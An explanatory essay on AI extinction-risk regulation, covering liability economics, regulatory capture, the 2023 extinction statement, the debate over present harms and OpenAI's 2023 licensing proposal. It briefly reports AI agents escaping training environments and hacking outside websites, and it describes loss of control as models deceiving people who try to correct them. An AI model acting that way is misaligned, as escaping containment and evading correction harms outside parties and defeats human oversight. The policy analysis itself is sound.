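# Whether AI should be regulated against existential risk, and the role of developers in setting public standards

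## Why extreme risk might call for regulation, and what regulatory capture is

One part of artificial intelligence (AI) policy concerns extreme risk, the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or human extinction. Since 2023, governments in the United States, Europe and elsewhere have debated laws to prevent such harm, and some have passed them. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have taken part in these debates throughout, sometimes asking for regulation and sometimes opposing it. Their critics say that an industry that asks for regulation usually expects to benefit from it.

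This dispute mixes two questions. The first is whether the law should address extreme risk at all. The second is who should write the standards, and how much of the writing should fall to the companies that will have to follow them. People hold every combination of answers. Someone may believe extinction is a real danger and, for that reason, want to keep developers from drafting the rules. Someone else may find talk of extinction overblown and still prefer that engineers at Google, rather than legislators, write whatever technical rules there are. Evidence that companies have too much influence therefore doesn't settle whether the risk is real, and proof that the risk is real would not entitle the companies to write the rules.

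### The main terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects or control over its future. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or very large damage from which people could recover. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, put the catastrophic threshold at roughly a tenth of the world's population and give the Black Death as a historical example. Legislators usually set a far lower threshold, measured in deaths or dollars. "Extreme risk" covers both existential and catastrophic risks. Present harms are those AI already causes, such as discrimination and fraud. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that work on social and catastrophic harms belongs to a single field, and that people should judge each effort on its merits.

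A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability at the time, and a developer is a company that trains one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the cost of such systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and counted only five to ten American firms that make them. A government can easily find a group this small, and its members can easily organise.

A standard specifies in writing what a developer must do or show, such as which dangers to test for and what to do if a test goes badly. Under self-regulation, companies write their own standards, and any enforcement is up to them. Under state regulation, the law imposes duties and an authority can punish companies that ignore them. Mixed arrangements are common, such as a law that gives legal force to a standard that companies helped draft.

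Researchers usually cite two routes to extreme harm. In misuse, people use a model to help make a biological weapon or attack the computer networks a country depends on. In loss of control, a model pursues goals its makers did not intend, and deceives or outmanoeuvres the people who try to correct it.

### The economic case for state action

The argument for regulation starts from who gets hurt, and it holds even if nobody at an AI company has bad intentions. When a product injures its buyers, they can buy elsewhere, so the seller has some reason to be careful before any court gets involved. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) contrasts these accidents with ones that harm third parties, where pressure from customers is mostly missing. The victims of an epidemic engineered with a model's help may never have heard of the model's developer. Economists call a cost that falls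 on people outside a transaction an externality.

The ordinary remedy is liability. If victims can sue, the prospect of paying damages will make the firm take care, but only as long as the firm can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard analysis of what happens when it cannot. An injurer with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 judgment the same as a $30,000 one, because it can lose only $30,000. Shavell also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on safety.

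The same reasoning applies to an AI developer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm worth $1 trillion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss to society is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion a year, so society should be willing to pay up to that much each year to remove the risk. The firm can lose at most what it is worth, so its own expected loss is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year. If it considered only its shareholders, it would spend no more than that. A safety programme that removed the risk for $4 billion a year would leave society $6 billion a year better off, but such a firm would reject it.

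In general, with a probability *p*, a loss *L* and a firm worth *A*, society would pay up to *p × L*, while the firm would pay up to *p* times whichever of *L* and *A* is smaller. With the chance fixed at 0.1% and the firm at $1 trillion:

| Size of the loss (invented) | Most that society would pay per year | Most that the firm would pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
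| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| $100 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion |

Liability gives a firm enough reason to prevent a loss as long as the firm is worth more than the loss, because the firm would have to pay for all of it. If the loss is larger, the firm pays no more than it is worth, however large the loss is.

The form of liability makes some difference. Under strict liability a firm pays for whatever harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Suppose a testing programme costs $800 million a year and halves the risk. A strictly liable firm would skip the programme, because it would save only $500 million a year in expected damages. Under a negligence rule, the firm would pay for the programme if the court accepted it as due care, because escaping liability would be worth $1 billion a year. If the programme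 cost $3 billion, the firm would refuse under either rule, even though the expected saving to society would be $5 billion. For a court to apply a negligence rule, someone also has to define due care for a frontier model.

Insurance might help close this gap. A fair premium for full cover would be $10 billion a year, and an insurer would lower it if it could see the firm becoming safer. The firm would not buy the policy voluntarily, since nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that it would never otherwise bear. Trout therefore wants the law to require a few major developers to carry catastrophe cover, ideally through a mutual insurer. As some evidence that this can work, Trout cites studies of environmental damage in other industries, which found strong signs that firms with few assets take too little care and that compulsory insurance can improve matters. But insurers run out of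 money too, and this kind of insurance addresses accidents rather than deliberate attacks.

Competition further discourages spending on safety. A developer that spent the full $10 billion out of conscience would have $10 billion a year less for chips and engineers than a rival that spent nothing. Much safety research must also be paid for up front, and rivals can use the published results for free, so each firm has a reason to wait for the others. Trout also points to the industry's shared reputation. A disaster at one company, comparable to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, would hurt all of them, but no single company gets the full benefit of preventing it. A rule that binds every developer removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

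In the extreme case of extinction, liability deters nothing, because there would be nobody left to sue, no court to hear the suit and no assets to seize. The people who run AI companies would die too, so their wish to stay alive gives them an incentive to be careful that the arithmetic above leaves out. But it works only on people who believe in the danger, and Trout expects founders to lean towards optimism. Legislators mostly tighten the rules after accidents. As Grey and Segerie observe, nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe that way, so prevention has to come first.

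None of this shows that a regulator would do better. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four factors that decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run. For extreme AI risk, inability to pay and the absence of a suit both favour regulation. Knowledge favours liability, because developers understand their models far better than any official does. The earlier *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) showed that both liability and regulation fall short, liability because some injurers cannot pay or are never sued, and regulation because the regulator knows too little.

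### The case against

The 0.1% in the example was invented, and sceptics think the real estimates are not much better. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. If the true figure is 0.001%, the $10 billion that society should pay shrinks to $100 million, which a large developer might well spend for its own reasons. If it is 1%, the sum grows to $100 billion. An argument whose conclusion can change a thousandfold depending on a guess is a poor basis for coercion. Disputes over such guesses recurred throughout the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm that the governor vetoed in 2024. Supporters of regulation can rightly answer that doing nothing also rests on a guess, that the probability is tiny, but this does not provide a better estimate.

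A second worry is that regulation will come too early. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) traces a pattern from the printing press to the elevator in which a new machine causes wonder, then fear, then legislation. The knowledge needed to write a good rule is scattered among users and firms, and much of it does not exist until people have tried things out. A legislature that acts early turns its guesses into law, and procedure then makes the law slow to change. Dickinson would rather rely on the general law of torts, contract and fraud, which judges can extend case by case. This is persuasive for familiar wrongs. If a chatbot defames someone, there is a plaintiff, a defendant who can pay and existing law to apply. But if a company causes a loss ten times its own size, Dickinson's preferred remedy is the one Shavell showed to be too weak.

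Safety rules also have downsides that people rarely notice. A rule that prevents $10 billion a year in expected losses but delays medicines and other benefits worth $15 billion leaves society $5 billion a year worse off. Patients who would have recovered with a delayed drug never learn of it, so they don't complain to legislators. Politicians have good reasons to respond to public fear even when it is excessive.

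Regulation can also concentrate power. Under licensing, a company needs official permission before it trains or releases certain models. This lets a handful of officials decide who may build the most capable AI, and the companies they permit face less competition. That should especially trouble people who worry about extreme risk. Grey and Segerie count a permanent totalitarian regime among the existential risks, so a rule that reduces one existential risk could increase another.

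Governments also make mistakes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which some companies create general-purpose AI and others, the specialists, adapt it for particular uses. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both. Across a wide range of settings, a weak minimum for the specialists alone can make the final product less safe than having no rule. Suitable minimums for both kinds of company improve both safety and performance, because they commit each side to doing its part. The result comes from a simplified game-theory model, and no one has tested it on a real market. Still, it counts against the popular compromise of regulating uses but not models, and equally against the view that a weak law is always better than none.

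### Regulatory capture

The failure of government that matters most for the developers' role is regulatory capture, the steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, by the industry's own effort. The classic source is an article of 1971 by the Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, who held that industries as a rule acquire their regulation, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". (Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out.)

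Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state, which are cash, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. Keeping newcomers out is worth more than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let in one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Would-be truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for interstate licences while the number of licensed carriers fell. Regulation of one industry sometimes benefited a rival industry. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railway.

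Stigler argues that voters tolerate this because each of them loses too little to bother opposing it. Oil import quotas cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, which was a large sum for the refiners but only a few dollars a month for each household.

Stigler conceded that some rules do burden an industry but called them exceptions, which shields his theory from counterexamples. Fifty years later, a retrospective in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, listed overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Stigler's best examples also concern licences and quotas whose main effect was to limit competition, so they are weaker evidence about rules meant to prevent accidents. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version of the theory, described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which a safety rule can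 do good overall and still favour large, established firms. American drug approval is an example, since big companies can afford to prove a drug safe and effective far more easily than small ones. The same point about compliance costs came up immediately when OpenAI proposed in 2023 that the government license AI developers.

In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained how rules that serve an industry can attract sincere public support. His example was the ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists publicly supported the ban on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, wanted it because it shut their legal competitors one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law and the bootleggers gave them practical support, without the two groups ever having to meet. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies this idea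 to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers who stand to profit. On this account the advocates can be sincere. They can also be right about the risk, because Yandle's theory covers only how a law gets passed, not whether the harm it targets is real.

Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the research distinguished a broad sense of "capture", in which special interests affect any kind of state intervention, from a narrow one, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agency that oversees them. The broad sense covers nearly every law, so calling a law captured in that sense is hardly a criticism. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought that scholars had been diagnosing capture far too freely. They wanted anyone alleging it to give a defensible account of what the public interest required, show that the industry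 intended and acted to move policy away from it, and show that policy shifted as a result. They also noted that captured rules may be too weak as well as too exclusive, since an industry may want to avoid regulation or to keep competitors out.

Whether California's 2018 privacy law counts as captured depends on what it is compared with. A wealthy property developer had threatened to put a strict privacy measure before the voters, and legislators rushed through their own statute to head it off. Dickinson recounts that they relied partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders that softened the statute's requirements, so the industry both intended to influence the law and acted to do so. The result was better for the industry than the ballot measure, but better for the public than no law, and Dickinson grants that it meaningfully expanded users' rights. Whether an AI law counts as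 captured likewise depends on what would have happened otherwise.

There are good reasons to expect regulatory capture in AI. In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that the field has enormous potential for capture, and Dickinson draws three reasons from the paper: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who want to know what a test of a frontier model can detect will often have to ask the people who built the model. Capture does not require bribery, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists the usual channels as expertise, the movement of staff between agencies and companies, and power over the agenda. Metcalf calls for caution about safety regulation and assesses proposals for limiting capture.

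Stigler's theory suggests that captured AI rules would create high barriers to entry. The experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* mostly feared that capture would instead lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews. Dean Ball, whose *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central government regulator, also doubts that barriers to entry are the main danger from technology companies, which have seldom lobbied for them in recent decades. Ball worries more that a central regulator would be lobbied by other groups whose incomes AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies.

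Influence over the agenda is hard to prove. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the 2025 proceedings of leading AI conferences and found 10 papers, out of about 18,000, on threats to users' thinking and mental health. They blame this partly on industry's influence over academic research, but they also mention that such harms are difficult to measure, which would produce the same gap without capture. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* study reviewed 100 articles published around four policy events between 2023 and 2025 and found 249 cases that fit known patterns of corporate influence. These cases are good evidence that companies tried to influence policy, but they only partly meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because a count of attempts doesn't show which rules would have been different without them.

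### What a speaker's self-interest shows

Even if AI companies profit from regulation, that does not show they are wrong when they say AI could kill everyone. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen depends on the model and on biology, not on the developer's share price. The same reasoning would also refute developers who call the danger a fantasy, because they have money at stake as well.

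A developer's self-interest affects how much its warning is worth as evidence. Suppose a developer is 80% likely to call its technology dangerous if the danger is real, and just as likely to do so if it isn't, because the warning makes the product look impressive or helps keep rivals out. Then the warning should neither raise nor lower a listener's estimate of the danger. A statement that goes against the speaker's interests deserves more weight, and so does conduct, such as support for a particular bill that would bind the speaker's own company.

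Developers' self-interest is also a reason to check their claims and proposals. Outsiders can ask for test results instead of assurances, look for clauses in a proposed rule that its sponsor already satisfies and its rivals do not, and insist that someone with no stake in the rule write it.

Trout's case for compulsory insurance is a small example, since Trout works for a company that insures AI. Trout discloses this and notes that the company did not fund the research. Readers don't have to trust Trout on the claim that liability stops deterring once damages exceed a firm's assets, because Shavell proved it in 1986 and they can check the calculation themselves. But the claim that an insurer could sensibly price the risk of a frontier model is a judgement about a market that Trout's employer hopes to serve, so a second opinion would be useful.

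## The 2023 extinction statement and the objection that present harms come first

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signers urged the world to make "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) lists among them the heads of three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed. Executives at Microsoft signed too, but Meta's leaders did not. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the total at more than 350.

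The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that contains no law, regulator, deadline or estimate of how likely extinction is. The center kept it short on purpose, explaining beside the text that people found the most severe risks hard to raise and that it wanted experts to know how many others took them seriously. The brevity also let people sign who would have disagreed about any actual bill. In March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had signed a letter asking AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, which would have delayed developers' work and cost them money. Chief executives gave up nothing by signing the May statement, so their signatures are poor evidence of which rules they would accept.

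The subject soon reached governments. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, notes that extinction came up at the White House and 10 Downing Street, and in the European Commission president's address to the European Parliament, all before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. The statement was not solely responsible, since the March letter and Hinton's departure from Google had already made news, and Altman had testified to the US Senate earlier in May. But critics also treat it as a turning point. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, single it out among the declarations that brought extinction into the British summit and the G7's talks on AI, and they think this made both worse.

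### The distraction argument

The objection is older than the statement. Two weeks before, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had warned readers to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". They wrote that a focus on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to the people AI affects today. Spelled out, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The public's attention and politicians' time are limited.
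2. Talk of extinction uses up attention and time that would otherwise go to harms AI is causing now.
3. Companies gain from this, because rules about future systems leave the products they sell today alone.

The first two premises are enough to conclude that present harms are neglected. The third adds a motive. Present harms could be neglected even if the third premise were false, since a diversion can happen without anyone profiting from it.

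In June 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In a rebuttal, Price quotes its claim that the spectre of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects other versions of the objection. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru saw warnings of existential risk as a diversion tactic by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted to focus on known problems such as misinformation, biased outputs and lost privacy.

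The center had tried to preempt this objection. In its press release, it called it crucial to address the harms people were already suffering. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use among them, but the sentence that people signed did not mention any of this.

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) extends the complaint to research priorities, arguing that safety researchers study misuse and existential risk while neglecting AI's effects on jobs. It cites a finding that advertisements for writing and coding work fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared.

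The debate returned to politics in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI declared their best models dangerous and asked for regulation. The Associated Press asked what they stood to gain, in a story ABC News ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, replied that existential risk was once again pushing aside dangers that exist now. Shoker gave the example of military AI, saying "these systems are already used to kill people". That example means the objection can't be dismissed by saying that present harms are mild. Shoker also thought that talk of unproven threats suited Silicon Valley better than talk of surveillance or the environmental impact of data centres.

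### Whether the companies gain

Whether the third premise is true depends on which models the law covers. If the law applies only to models with some ability that no model yet has, a company can support it without changing its current practices. The company would have to change them if the law covered models already on sale. The 2023 statement is compatible with either law.

AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry's most successful strategy* argues that AI executives warn of existential risk as a deliberate tactic. It says that other industries accused of causing harm ask for more evidence, while AI executives point to a larger harm in the future. It adds that even the nuclear industry never tried this, since it always played its risks down. But that comparison weakens the argument, because if frightening the public were a good way to avoid regulation, nuclear companies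 would probably have tried it at some point over the decades. Swoboda and colleagues make the more obvious point that the strategy would be risky, because frightened legislators may well regulate the products on sale now.

Companies can also use the objection that present harms come first to argue against a law on extinction risk, just as they can use extinction risk to draw attention away from their current products. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserve full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta, like other developers, had products to protect, and it protected them by talking about the present.

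### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Swoboda and colleagues split the argument into four supposed effects of talking about extinction: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for future systems. For each, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would detract from work on present harms.

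Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear does. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives were also prominent in policy on their industries, usually playing down the risks. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed the one on catastrophic harm, and President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they acknowledge some trade-offs.

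The paper's best point is the one about legislation, because it concerns what politicians did. Its evidence on companies is thin. Google's chief executive did call biased images from the company's Gemini model unacceptable, but one apology for a product is weak evidence of what Google's lobbyists emphasise. Risto Uuk, one of its authors, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter, so the defence comes partly from the people being criticised.

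They add that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady, judging by Google searches and by the funding of organisations in the field. This doesn't answer the objection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parliament spent 10 hours debating AI in 2022, 6 of them on present harms, and 40 hours in 2023, 12 of them on present harms. Time spent on present harms doubled, while their share fell from 60% to 30%. Whether talk of extinction did damage depends on what would have happened without it:

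- If ChatGPT's fame would have produced 40 hours of debate anyway, with the old share intact, present harms would have got 24 hours. They lost 12.
- If fear of extinction brought about the extra debate, present harms would have got only their old 6 hours. They gained 6.

A rise in searches is consistent with both explanations. Telling them apart requires comparing people who heard about extinction risk with similar people who did not.

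### The survey experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) made this comparison in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruited through the survey platform Prolific Academic in samples balanced for ideology and gender. They registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about existential risk from AI. A second group read about present dangers, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the writing style would not vary with the topic.

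Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. Reading about existential risk raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If it also distracted them from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen.

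| What people rated about present harms | Study | Scale | Change after reading about existential risk | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
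| Their impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, adjusted for the many comparisons the researchers made. Only the first rise is clearly distinguishable from chance. Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to what the distraction argument predicts.

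The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The third study's estimate was a rise of 0.11, and its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4. That range includes a slight fall but not one of 0.42. However, the third study had no British participants, so it could not have detected a fall that occurred only in Britain.

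Present harms remained people's main concern even after they had read about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, likewise reports that concern rises when messages are about lost jobs or mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. If such warnings barely move the public, they can hardly be diverting its energy from present harms, though they may be diverting campaigners' energy.

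### What a survey cannot measure

These experiments refute the distraction argument as a claim about what ordinary readers worry about, at least just after they have read a few headlines. But survey respondents can rate two dangers nine out of ten each without giving anything up. The premise that attention is limited is much more plausible for institutions, because a summit has a fixed number of sessions and a ministry that hires virologists to test models has fewer posts left for labour lawyers.

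Domínguez Hernández and colleagues wrote about these institutions a year before the experiments came out. They reviewed 167 papers on foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products, and sorted the risks and harms into 14 kinds, from those that affect individuals to those that affect the biosphere. They contrasted this literature with the British summit and the G7 talks, where technical safety and catastrophe dominated, and called the difference a "visibility gap". They attributed the gap to private interests, geopolitics and unequal power, and said that the communities most harmed by AI rarely take part in decisions about it.

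The gap is real, but a literature review cannot show what caused it. Even if nobody had mentioned extinction, the summit might have dealt with trade or productivity rather than biased hiring software, or never taken place. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally take up global dangers, as climate summits deal with warming before local air pollution. This is reasonable, but bias and lost jobs cross borders too, and the British government still chose which dangers to put first.

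Funding is just as hard to judge. Swoboda and colleagues report that AI ethics organisations kept their grants, but this doesn't show that they kept pace with a field that was growing very fast. The objection remains a plausible suspicion about agendas, money and expertise that nobody has properly tested. Hoes and Gilardi have tested it on public opinion and found little evidence for it.

### Caring about both

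Price thinks this is a false choice. The worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, and Price accuses *Nature* of forgetting this. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price offers that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk for a technology that might kill everyone. Even at that rate, one gamble with eight billion lives has an expected toll of 800 deaths. The principle shows that extinction deserves some attention while the experts disagree, but not how much. It also doesn't answer the claim that extinction diverts attention from present harms, since worrying about one danger can take time away from another even when the worry is justified.

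A more ambitious response is to deny that present harms and existential risk are separate. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system causes sudden ruin, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken institutions over the years until a shock causes a collapse from which humanity cannot recover. Kasirzadeh, who had signed the 2023 statement, illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040. By then, fabricated videos have ruined public debate, automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance has destroyed trust in government, and insecure household devices let hackers attack national power grids. An AI-driven attack then blacks out grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, disinformation hampers the response, and regional conflicts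 grow into larger wars.

No step in the story requires a superintelligence, and several begin with harms that already exist. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) had similarly argued that present AI can make other existential risks worse.

The argument is weakest at its last step, from disaster to permanent ruin. Past civilisations collapsed and humanity survived. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But those economies also recovered, so the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread than that their damage is permanent. Kasirzadeh proposes computer simulations to test the idea, and until someone runs them, the argument shows only that such a collapse is conceivable. Campaigners against present harms also have reason to be wary of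 the argument. If discrimination matters because it might contribute to the end of civilisation, then discrimination without that risk seems to matter less, which few of them would accept.

### Shared duties and competing ones

Legal duties offer a simpler way to reconcile the two concerns, since several seem to address both present harms and extinction risk. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (*TIME*, 2023) that dealing with AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. In 2026, according to the Associated Press, AI agents from leading labs escaped their training environments and hacked into outside websites. This harmed the websites' owners and was also a small case of the loss of control that people fear on a larger scale. A duty to report such incidents would help both the owners and regulators watching for something worse.

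A rule requiring developers to test models before release can cover both biased answers and advice on making pathogens, though the two tests need different experts. Liability is more useful against present harms, because a large developer can usually afford to pay for them.

The two aims compete most directly over whom a law covers. A law against extreme harm is easiest to write for the few companies that train frontier models, which legislators can identify by the amount of computation they use. Such a law would not cover a company that rejects job applicants with a small, biased screening program. California's governor gave a similar reason for the veto, saying that the bill overlooked the risks of smaller, specialised models. A law against discriminatory decisions can cover thousands of employers and banks but still miss a developer that trains a dangerous model and never sells it. Neither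 law would settle how an army may use AI to choose its targets, which is the harm Shoker had in mind.

The two kinds of law also need different regulators. Kasirzadeh suggests central control for decisive risks, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of bodies for accumulating risks, with each body monitoring one sector and sharing its findings. Kasirzadeh wants both, but a legislature with money for only one would have to choose between them.

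A remedy for one harm can also worsen another. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues count the concentration of data, computing power and skills in a few companies as a source of harm in its own right. Licensing might make misuse less likely but increase that concentration.

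## OpenAI's 2023 proposal to license AI developers

Two weeks before the extinction statement, on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to require companies like OpenAI to get a licence. ChatGPT was less than six months old. Several senators said that Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, pointed out that a commission has to license a nuclear power plant before anyone can build it. He asked whether AI tools should need a licence too, and Altman replied that OpenAI had been calling for this.

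Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, records the plan in its shortest form, which Altman gave when Senator John Kennedy asked what rules each witness would make as king or queen for a day:

- A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", and could take the licence away.
- Safety standards would consist of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. A model would have to pass before release.
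- Independent experts would audit the results, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such a scheme. "I love my current job," Altman answered, and offered to recommend other people.

The plan depended on which models would need a licence. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that a threshold of computing power would be easiest to write, but that a list of capabilities would be more accurate. Pressed for examples, he suggested a model that could help create novel biological agents, or one that could influence a person's behaviour or beliefs. The second example is very broad. Another witness had just described research to the senators in which chatbots changed users' views, so the test might have covered GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling. Yet Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were not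 meant for what models could already do.

Altman (2023) was more cautious in the written version, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, where he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements". Registration is much weaker than licensing because a company only has to tell the government about its model.

### The other two witnesses

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies, also wanted an agency but trusted the companies much less. His model was the Food and Drug Administration. Before releasing a product to 100 million people, anyone would have to convince outside scientists that its benefits outweighed its harms, and the agency could recall the product afterwards. This would have covered chatbots already in use, because the requirement depended on the number of users rather than on a future level of capability.

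Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, opposed a new agency. IBM wanted "precision regulation", in which existing agencies would enforce rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. When Graham questioned her, Montgomery conceded that some tools might need a licence. Hirono doubted that rules on uses could work for a general-purpose model, since people can use the same tool to write a joke or to help commit election fraud.

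Both companies' proposals suited their businesses. IBM mostly supplied AI to other companies, and its proposal to regulate how AI is used would have put much of the burden on those customers. Under OpenAI's proposal, its main products would probably have stayed on sale unchanged.

At the hearing, Altman and Marcus also raised an early version of the objection that critics later made to licensing. Asked about the perils of an agency, Altman said it could slow American industry so much that China got ahead, or impose burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company couldn't. Altman said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Marcus agreed and added the risk of regulatory capture, describing rules that achieve nothing except to keep out "the little players". Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, had spent 20 years as Connecticut's attorney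 general and was more worried about resources. He warned that the companies could "run circles around" any agency without money and scientists of its own.

### From a national licence to a world inspectorate

Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) went further, proposing an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI systems far more capable than any that existed. The authority could inspect developers, require audits and restrict deployment. Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote the proposal, also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much capabilities grew each year, which would have restricted OpenAI's own research.

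OpenAI's proposal would have exempted companies and open-source projects below a "significant capability threshold" from licences and audits. It described the risks of existing systems as similar to those of other internet technologies, so the exemption would have protected ChatGPT as well as start-ups. Meanwhile, OpenAI was lobbying for lighter requirements in the European Union's AI law, which was much closer to passing than the licensing proposal.

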